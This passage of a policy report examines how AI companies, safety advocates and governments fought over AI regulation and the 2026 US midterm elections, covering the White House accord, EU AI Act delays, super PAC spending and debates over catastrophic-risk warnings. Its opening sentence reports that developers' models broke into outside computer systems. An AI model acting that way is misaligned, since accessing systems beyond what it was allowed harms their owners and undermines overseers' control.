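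In September, after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems, Congress still had not agreed on a response. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a safety bill, but both told Everett and Gold that no committee would act before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), Congress could plausibly pass, at most, a weak measure on electricity costs by then.

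### The White House accord on superintelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. The accord's name uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a separate order issued that day that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use.

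The text takes up a single page. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
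3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law eventually, but set no date.

Trump negotiated the accord with the industry it covers. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a White House lunch where Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met the executives. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left. The report mentions no safety advocate or independent researcher at the table, although Amodei had been calling for AI development to slow down. Afterwards Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting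 responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. It could still be enforced indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would therefore take a legal risk, though one that merely did the agreed work badly probably would not.

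In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). The six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, but the deadlines don't determine how much the auditors can see or publish, which mattered most in METR's work at Anthropic.

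OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. Two years later they signed an accord that asks for voluntary audits. They may have changed their minds after the hacking incidents, or they may object less to an audit than to a state that can punish them for failing one. The accord is a modest gain for safety advocates over having no federal policy, but it lets politicians who oppose a law argue that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

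### Europe kept its rules and postponed some of them

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further than any law in the United States. Companies that offer general-purpose models must disclose information about them, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission can fine a model's developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million.

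Developers lobbied against these duties from the start. Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately told EU officials that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves. It also reported that a later draft included some of the changes OpenAI wanted. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on general-purpose models with voluntary codes of conduct. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had pressed for lighter rules. The European Parliament rejected the proposal, and the Act kept binding duties.

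The argument then moved to a code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. Independent experts, including Bengio, drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors and criticizes lobbying, reported that model developers had dedicated workshops with the drafters, while most other participants had more limited access. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to an optional list, but kept loss of control and help with weapons on the compulsory list.

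The final code, from July 2025, still expects companies to use outside evaluators for their most powerful models, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do.

That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause major parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed in May 2026 to move the start date from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, they moved it from August 2027 to August 2028.

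Lobbying is one plausible cause of the delay, since technology companies had raised their annual spending on EU lobbying to about €151 million, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count. Another is that the bodies that write the technical standards had fallen behind schedule, so companies would have had to follow rules whose details did not exist yet. European leaders were also worried about economic growth, and the Trump administration was threatening tariffs over EU technology rules. The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, so it weakened Europe's protection from present harms more than its protection from catastrophic risk.

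### A developer that lost to the Pentagon

Anthropic's wealth did not protect it in its dispute with the US Department of Defense. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of defence work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department soon after the dispute became public.

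Anthropic challenged two government designations of the company as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

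This case shows that a government can defeat a very rich company when national security is at issue and judges are reluctant to second-guess officials. It is weak evidence that safety advocates can do the same, because Anthropic was the side asking for limits on AI, and a rival developer that reached terms with the government gained from Anthropic's defeat. The designation also did not cripple Anthropic, which went public in a record offering in November.

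### What each camp wanted and got

In the table below, "industry" means the developers and investors that opposed the stricter version of each measure. Anthropic was often not among them.

| Case | What safety advocates wanted | What industry wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (2024) | Duty of care, audits, ability to shut models down | No bill | Vetoed |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Published plans, incident reports, audits | Lighter or federal rules | Law without audits |
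| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | Similar duties and a ban on releasing dangerous models | Veto or a weaker text | Law without the ban |
| Preemption in the budget bill (2025) | State laws left alone | Ten-year freeze | Removed, 99 to 1 |
| Preemption in the defence bill (2025) | State laws left alone | Federal override | Left out |
| Executive order on state laws (December 2025) | No federal interference | Federal action against state laws | Threats of lawsuits and lost funding, no override |
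| Executive order on security (June 2026) | Longer government review | 14 days of early access | 30 days, voluntary |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | Stronger federal rules | An end to differing state rules | Not passed |
| White House accord (2026) | Binding rules | Self-regulation | Voluntary controls and audits |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Binding duties | Voluntary codes | Binding duties |
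| EU rules on high-risk uses | Start in August 2026 | Two-year pause | Delayed by 12 to 16 months |
| Pentagon dispute (2026) | Limits on weapons and surveillance | Divided | No limits, Anthropic excluded from defence work |

### Which pattern fits?

Developers lost twice on preemption despite having more money than their opponents. Preemption would have changed existing policy, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that money helps those seeking to change policy less than those defending it. Developers have avoided a binding federal safety law, an outcome that required no change in policy.

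Industry can weaken rules but usually cannot block them. Developers defeated SB 1047, but a narrower law replaced it within a year. The RAISE Act lost its release ban, and the EU kept its rules but postponed some of them. A weaker final text does not by itself prove that industry was powerful, though, because most bills get weaker before they become law, and advocates may ask for more than they expect to get.

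California and New York dropped compulsory audits, the release ban and large penalties, all of which could have cost developers a lot. They kept the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and several leading developers were already publishing such plans. This matches the four-step argument's prediction that expensive remedies are the most likely to be neglected. The EU's binding duties and large fines are the main exception.

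Public attention explains some of the results. The ten-year freeze began as a few paragraphs in a large budget bill and failed after governors, attorneys general and parents' groups noticed it. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act in private talks, as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when it was one of the most widely discussed state bills in the country. And in September 2026, when alarm about AI was unusually high, Trump responded with a voluntary accord. Attention seems to push politicians to act without determining how strict their measures will be.

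A politician's party is a poor guide to which side wins. Democratic governors weakened bills that Democratic legislators had written, while Republican governors helped to defeat a measure that a Republican president supported. The office a politician holds may matter more. Lindblom's argument implies that a governor worries about investment in the whole state, and a company that has failed to persuade a majority of legislators may need to persuade only one governor. The president's position also matters, and Trump's has made a binding federal law unlikely. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, though Trump could still veto a bill. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

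These cases do not isolate the effect of money. Developers had more of it than safety advocates in every contest, so there is no comparable fight in which the advocates were richer. The cases also influenced one another, since SB 53 was a response to the veto of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act borrowed from SB 53. A dozen cases are also too few. Suppose a tenfold spending advantage raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 64%, one of the illustrative values from the contest formula. Over ten independent contests, the richer side would win 6.4 on average instead of 5, a difference that luck could easily produce or hide. A researcher would need about 100 contests to have a good chance of detecting it.

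State legislatures could supply enough bills to study the effect of lobbying. In 2025 alone, 38 states passed AI laws. A researcher could compare bills that faced heavy lobbying with similar bills that faced little, and record which provisions each one lost. The hardest part would be accounting for companies lobbying most against the bills they fear most.

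## What did the super PACs achieve in the 2026 US elections?

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, but there is little evidence that they changed who won. Most of their candidates won their primaries (the votes in which each party chooses its nominee), largely because the super PACs backed favourites. In the general election in November, they lost the close race on which they spent the most. The money may have had more effect on how legislators behave, which election results do not measure.

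### How the two networks are built

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

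Public First began a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind these super PACs. The terms forbid using the money to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026), but the nonprofit can spend it on educating the public about AI, which leaves more of its other donations free for elections. Anthropic's executives and staff have also given to the super PACs personally, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

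Separate arms let a network present itself differently to each party's voters. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement did not explicitly mention AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that both networks' advertisements largely avoided the subject.

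Both networks follow the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake raised a huge sum, attacked a few of the industry's opponents and backed its allies in both parties. It took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, digital currencies that usually track the dollar, and CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of the spending. That is plausible but hard to prove, because President Trump also supported the industry. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

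### What they raised and what they spent

In April 2026 Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. CNBC found that the two groups had by then spent at least $44 million on candidates for Congress, a fifth of what they said they had raised.

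Counts differ on which side had spent more by late June. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Transformer's figures of $22 million for the light-regulation camp and nearly $28 million for the pro-safety side. CNBC counted more than $24 million for Leading the Future and $20 million for Public First, probably because it left out smaller safety groups. On either count, the two sides' spending was much closer than it is in lobbying.

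The safety side's spending lead depended on a single race. Its groups spent $19 million to elect Alex Bores, while Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him. Across all other races, the light-regulation camp spent about $14 million and the safety side about $9 million.

At the end of June, Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million left between them, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million, according to filings cited in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and a little over $10 million after that, so smaller groups appear to account for a good deal of the final total of $79 million.

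Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Its known spending on Congress accounts for well under half of the rest of the $140 million. Some of the money went elsewhere, for instance to a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). The network also runs Build American AI, the nonprofit behind the influencer campaign. The $140 million may also have included pledges that donors had not yet paid, which would explain part of the gap.

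### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, the state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sataua reports that all outside groups together spent more than $40 million on the race, which made it the most expensive House primary of the election.

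Leading the Future says it supports the RAISE Act in its final form. CNBC reports that the network opposed Bores, who wrote the act, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version that Governor Hochul later weakened. Opposing him while accepting the law makes sense if the aim is to discourage other legislators from writing strict bills.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. After winning, he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. The light-regulation camp therefore gained little if it only wanted a different vote on AI bills. It may have gained more from keeping Bores out of Congress, because a member who specialises in AI can draft bills and recruit colleagues as well as vote.

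Leading the Future probably did not cause Bores's defeat. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into supporting him. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning.

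The attacks made Bores better known, but he also had $19 million of support from safety groups. His rise in the polls could have come from sympathy over the attacks, the advertising in his favour or ordinary campaigning. Nobody can separate these effects using the final result alone, and it would be hard even with a good series of polls, because the spending on the two sides overlapped.

### Why a high win rate proves little

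Both networks backed mostly winners in the primaries. By early July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced a vote. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and they won all but Bores's race.

A super PAC can achieve this kind of record without changing any results. Suppose it backs 20 candidates, 18 with a 95% chance of winning and two with a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect about 18 wins, a success rate of roughly 90%.

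The win rate would hardly change if the money worked. If a super PAC backs n candidates, and its money raises the chance of winning by d in the m races that are close, its expected win rate rises by

m × d / n

In this example, money that raised the chances of the two candidates in close races from 50% to 60% would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. A useful scorecard would therefore count close races separately.

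Fairshake's high success rate in 2026 came mostly from backing favourites. A spokesman claimed a rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. Choosing sides in those 18 races by coin toss would do at least as well about 40% of the time.

Super PACs may benefit from spending money on favourites. White argues that they do it to reward loyalty and to look powerful. A safe incumbent doesn't need the help but may remember who gave it, and that gratitude could matter when a committee writes an AI bill.

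### The general election

The AI networks spent far less in the general election than in the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Public First had spent $1.1 million by October 26.

The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres, spent $4.8 million during the year on Darline Graham, a Republican who took over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. Graham said in a debate that the country needed to build data centres. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%.

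The table lists some of the other close or closely watched races.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montana's 1st district | American Mission spent $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina's 1st district | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, and Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Florida's 25th district | Think Big spent $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), and Defending Our Values spent $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
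| Alabama's 2nd district | Public First's network spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado's 8th district | Public First's network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Defending Our Values spent $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Some of these amounts come from Sataua and the rest from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Neither camp did well with Republicans. In Florida, Public First spent more than three times as much as the light-regulation camp, but the candidate it backed lost to theirs. Public First nevertheless called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

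The national result explains much of the super PACs' record. Democrats won both the House and the Senate (Hallas, 2026, *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028*), and the light-regulation camp had spent more on Republicans. Just before the vote, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put the camp's spending at $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats.

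South Carolina fits the national pattern too. A poll published on October 28 had Graham and Andrews tied at 48%, and Andrews won by 4.4 points. Nationally, Democrats did a little over four points better than public information had suggested, according to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026). A similar error in South Carolina would produce almost exactly Andrews's margin. But this doesn't explain why the race was tied in a state where Republicans usually win easily. The attacks over data centres may have helped to make it close.

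On the same day, voters also decided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. These votes are clearer evidence of public opinion than any candidate's win, because each measure asked about data centres alone. But opponents had managed to put the question on the ballot in these places, so voters there may have been unusually hostile to data centres. People can also vote against a data centre because of its noise or electricity use without wanting stricter safety tests for AI models.

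### Did the money fail, deter legislators or backfire?

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The results in close races support him, but they would look poor even if the money had helped somewhat, because super PACs often step in when a candidate they need is in trouble. A researcher would have to compare Graham's result with those of similar Republicans who had no AI money behind them to find out whether the money gained her any votes.

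Winning elections may also not be the super PACs' main purpose. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians." A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a strict bill before it reached a vote. Bachrach and Baratz criticized Dahl's method for missing this kind of power.

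A threat can work without much spending, so Leading the Future's may have worked despite the group's caution in the autumn. Its remaining $20 million would pay for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that the first advertisements against Bores ran shortly before news emerged that Hochul was considering weakening the RAISE Act, which suggests that they may have influenced her. But technology companies were lobbying her directly at the time, which is a simpler explanation for the changes to the act.

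The super PACs do not seem to have deterred other legislators from backing AI bills. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC he had seen more AI bills introduced, though he has an interest in saying so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won a state senate race after criticising AI super PACs and refusing to drop an AI transparency bill that the White House opposed. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored an early state AI law, defeated Evans for a seat in Congress.

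Safety groups spent more than two dollars supporting Bores for every dollar Leading the Future spent attacking him, which may have reassured other legislators. A sponsor of the next AI bill may expect similar help, but the safety side could not afford to spend this much on many candidates at once. The threat of such attacks has probably also looked weaker since November. White argues that super PACs like Fairshake have leverage because lawmakers fear them, and that heavy losses reduce that fear.

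The next Congress will provide better evidence of whether the spending deters legislators. If it does, those with reason to fear a primary challenge should have become less willing to sponsor binding AI bills since August 2025, compared with colleagues in secure seats. Researchers could check this from public records, but would have to allow for members losing interest in AI for other reasons.

The spending may also have helped the other side by drawing attention to AI. Bores told The Intercept that the money had raised the issue's profile. Leading the Future also prompted the creation of Public First, which fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that a well-funded push for change usually provokes opposition. Guardrails Alliance, whose backers include technology workers, then ran advertisements criticising candidates' positions on AI, which the two large networks had avoided. It supported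 Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who called AI the most important issue of the election and won a Senate seat in Michigan.

The public was already angry about data centres, however, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits this anger with helping Democrats in important races. Super PAC money gave opponents a convenient target, as in South Carolina, but voters also disliked data centres for reasons unrelated to campaign finance. The case for a backlash against super PAC spending is strongest in the Bores race, where the attacks gave a little-known candidate national attention. In most other races, few voters would have connected an advertisement that never mentioned AI with an AI company.

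### What voters cannot find out, and what might change

Most of Leading the Future's donors are public, but the companies it pays are not. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about this with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. Its *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* explains that two new companies, which seemed to exist only on paper, had received 96.8% of Think Big's payments and 94.4% of American Mission's. The group argues that the super PACs must name the businesses that made their advertisements and did their other work.

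Leading the Future says its methods are legal. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's reporting, notes that the FEC has too few sitting members to act on the complaint. By late October the two super PACs had paid the companies a total of about $39 million.

Voters cannot see who supplied much of Public First's election money. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, and it gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, when that PAC was spending heavily on Bores. Anthropic's terms rule out its own donations as the source. Carson says the nonprofit has also received money from employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. Keeping its donors secret weakens Public First's case for more transparency from AI developers.

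Campaign Legal Center proposes stronger disclosure rules, better enforcement of the ban on coordination between super PACs and candidates, and an end to unlimited election spending by companies and wealthy individuals.

Disclosure is the easiest of these to achieve. In *Citizens United*, the 2010 case that opened the way to super PACs, the Supreme Court also ruled eight to one that the government can require political spenders to name their donors, as the Brennan Center notes. The proposed DISCLOSE Act would require every group that spends on federal campaigns to name its major donors. That would reveal who funds Public First's campaigns, but a new rule would achieve little while the FEC cannot enforce the existing ones.

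The coordination rules matter less for AI money because the AI networks choose candidates to suit their own aims and can reward or threaten politicians without speaking to them. By contrast, Campaign Legal Center (2023) describes super PACs that candidates' close allies run on their behalf, and fundraising events where candidates mix with large donors.

Ending unlimited spending would have the largest effect, but it would require a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment. It would also restrict both camps. Safety advocates have come closest to matching the light-regulation camp in elections, so a strict limit might leave them relying more on lobbying, where developers have a much larger advantage.

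## Do warnings of catastrophe get too much attention or too little?

Warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe have received a lot of attention but led to few binding rules. Some critics say these warnings draw attention away from the harms AI is already causing. Neither experiments on public opinion nor the record of what US legislators have discussed and passed gives this claim much support. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether the warnings divert funders' money or legislators' time from work on present harms.

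### Too little, because developers profit from speed

People who think catastrophic risk is neglected mostly blame the developers' incentives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, as saying that AI companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The company that wins this race would keep much of the profit, while everyone would share any harm. Anthropic, for example, was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public. If one of its models caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most 15% of the damage, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth.

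Many people inside the companies also want outside help to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that the companies are developing AI at full speed while practically begging for regulation or a global pause.

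Companies would behave this way in the collective action problem that Anwar and colleagues describe. It also means that some developers publicise the danger themselves, so the complaint that warnings are neglected is more convincing if it means they prompt too little action rather than get too little attention.

### Too much, because a rich network promotes them

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped fund. Horizon paid the salaries of AI fellows who worked in Congress, federal departments and think tanks. Critics told Politico that this network was pushing officials to focus on an AI apocalypse over other problems, and that the resulting rules might suit leading developers with ties to Open Philanthropy.

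Horizon denied that it existed to promote one view of AI. Congress has few technical experts of its own and has long accepted fellows paid by outside organisations. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through a separate programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The objection to outside funding is reasonable, but it applies to both sides. Knowing who pays a fellow also does not show what the fellow advised or whether anybody listened.

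The evidence of influence is better for President Biden's executive order on AI, also from October 2023. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, helped draft it.

Much of this influence did not last. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. At an AI summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Some of the order's approach survived at state level, where California's SB 53 used the same 10²⁶ threshold. The network's access to federal officials gave it much less influence under a president who disagreed with it, which fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that a president's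 support matters more than resources.

Some critics object to the warnings regardless of who funds them. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords has said that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though its committee accepted that a catastrophe could not be ruled out.

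*Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The median machine-learning researcher in one survey put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%, which is 50,000 times higher. This is a good reason to study the risk, but it doesn't settle how much money or legislative time to give it. Nobody can check the 5% estimate against past cases, and almost any invented disaster would justify a large budget if a tiny probability were enough.

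### Do they crowd out present harms and flatter the companies?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) to a set of related movements that includes effective altruism. They argue that people from these movements have funded both the companies building such systems and the researchers who warn about them. In their view, the companies can then present themselves as saving humanity from a danger they are creating, while harms to workers and marginalised groups get less attention.

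The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a related argument in *Artificial Power* (2025). It calls artificial general intelligence "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine will soon cure diseases and fix the climate, complaints about its electricity use or effect on wages can seem petty.

Job loss is one present harm that safety researchers have often left to others. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the field focuses on misuse and existential risk and overlooks what AI does to people's livelihoods. It cites research that found a 21% drop in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT came out.

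The claim that talk of catastrophe causes neglect of present harms depends on several steps, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each of them. For example, talk of existential risk would have to increase hype and investment, and the extra investment would have to distract people from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people worry about extinction. It also says that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

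OpenAI's old exit agreements restricted criticism of every kind, including from staff who were worried about extinction. This counts against the idea that the company used existential risk to distract the public from ordinary harms, because it would then have had less reason to silence those staff.

### Can safety language work against regulation?

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use technical safety measures to avoid or influence the law. One of their examples is synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. A company that makes synthetic medical records from real patients' files and trains a model on them can argue that privacy law does not cover the training, because none of the records belongs to a real person. The technique may well protect patients, but it may also leave regulators unable to examine what the company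 does with the results.

Yew and Judge make a similar argument about safety tests. If developers design the tests and set voluntary standards, lawmakers may rely on those instead of creating independent oversight. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that safety rules protect established companies from competition, because here the companies gain by avoiding rules.

The White House accord fits their account fairly well, since opponents of a law can point to it as a voluntary alternative. But a voluntary practice can also make a law easier to pass. Several developers published safety plans before California required them to, which made it hard for the industry to argue that compliance was impossible. One sign of a company's motives is whether it still supports a practice when a government proposes penalties for not following it.

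### The experiments on crowding out

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

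Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines about existential risks, each with a short opening text. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in topic. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

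The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
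| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If warnings of catastrophe drew people's attention away from present harms, the last seven changes should be negative. Six are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in the second study, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

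The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, but they measured reactions to a few headlines at one sitting, and years of coverage could have a different effect. More importantly, a person can rate two dangers 9 out of 10, but an hour of a senator's time or a dollar of a foundation's money can go to only one of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the results leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

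### What legislators and funders did

News coverage is a natural place to look for crowding out, but counts that separate the two kinds of risk are hard to find. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of UK headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often has existential themes. But alarming headlines can also be about lost jobs or cheating at school, so counting them doesn't show how many warn of extinction.

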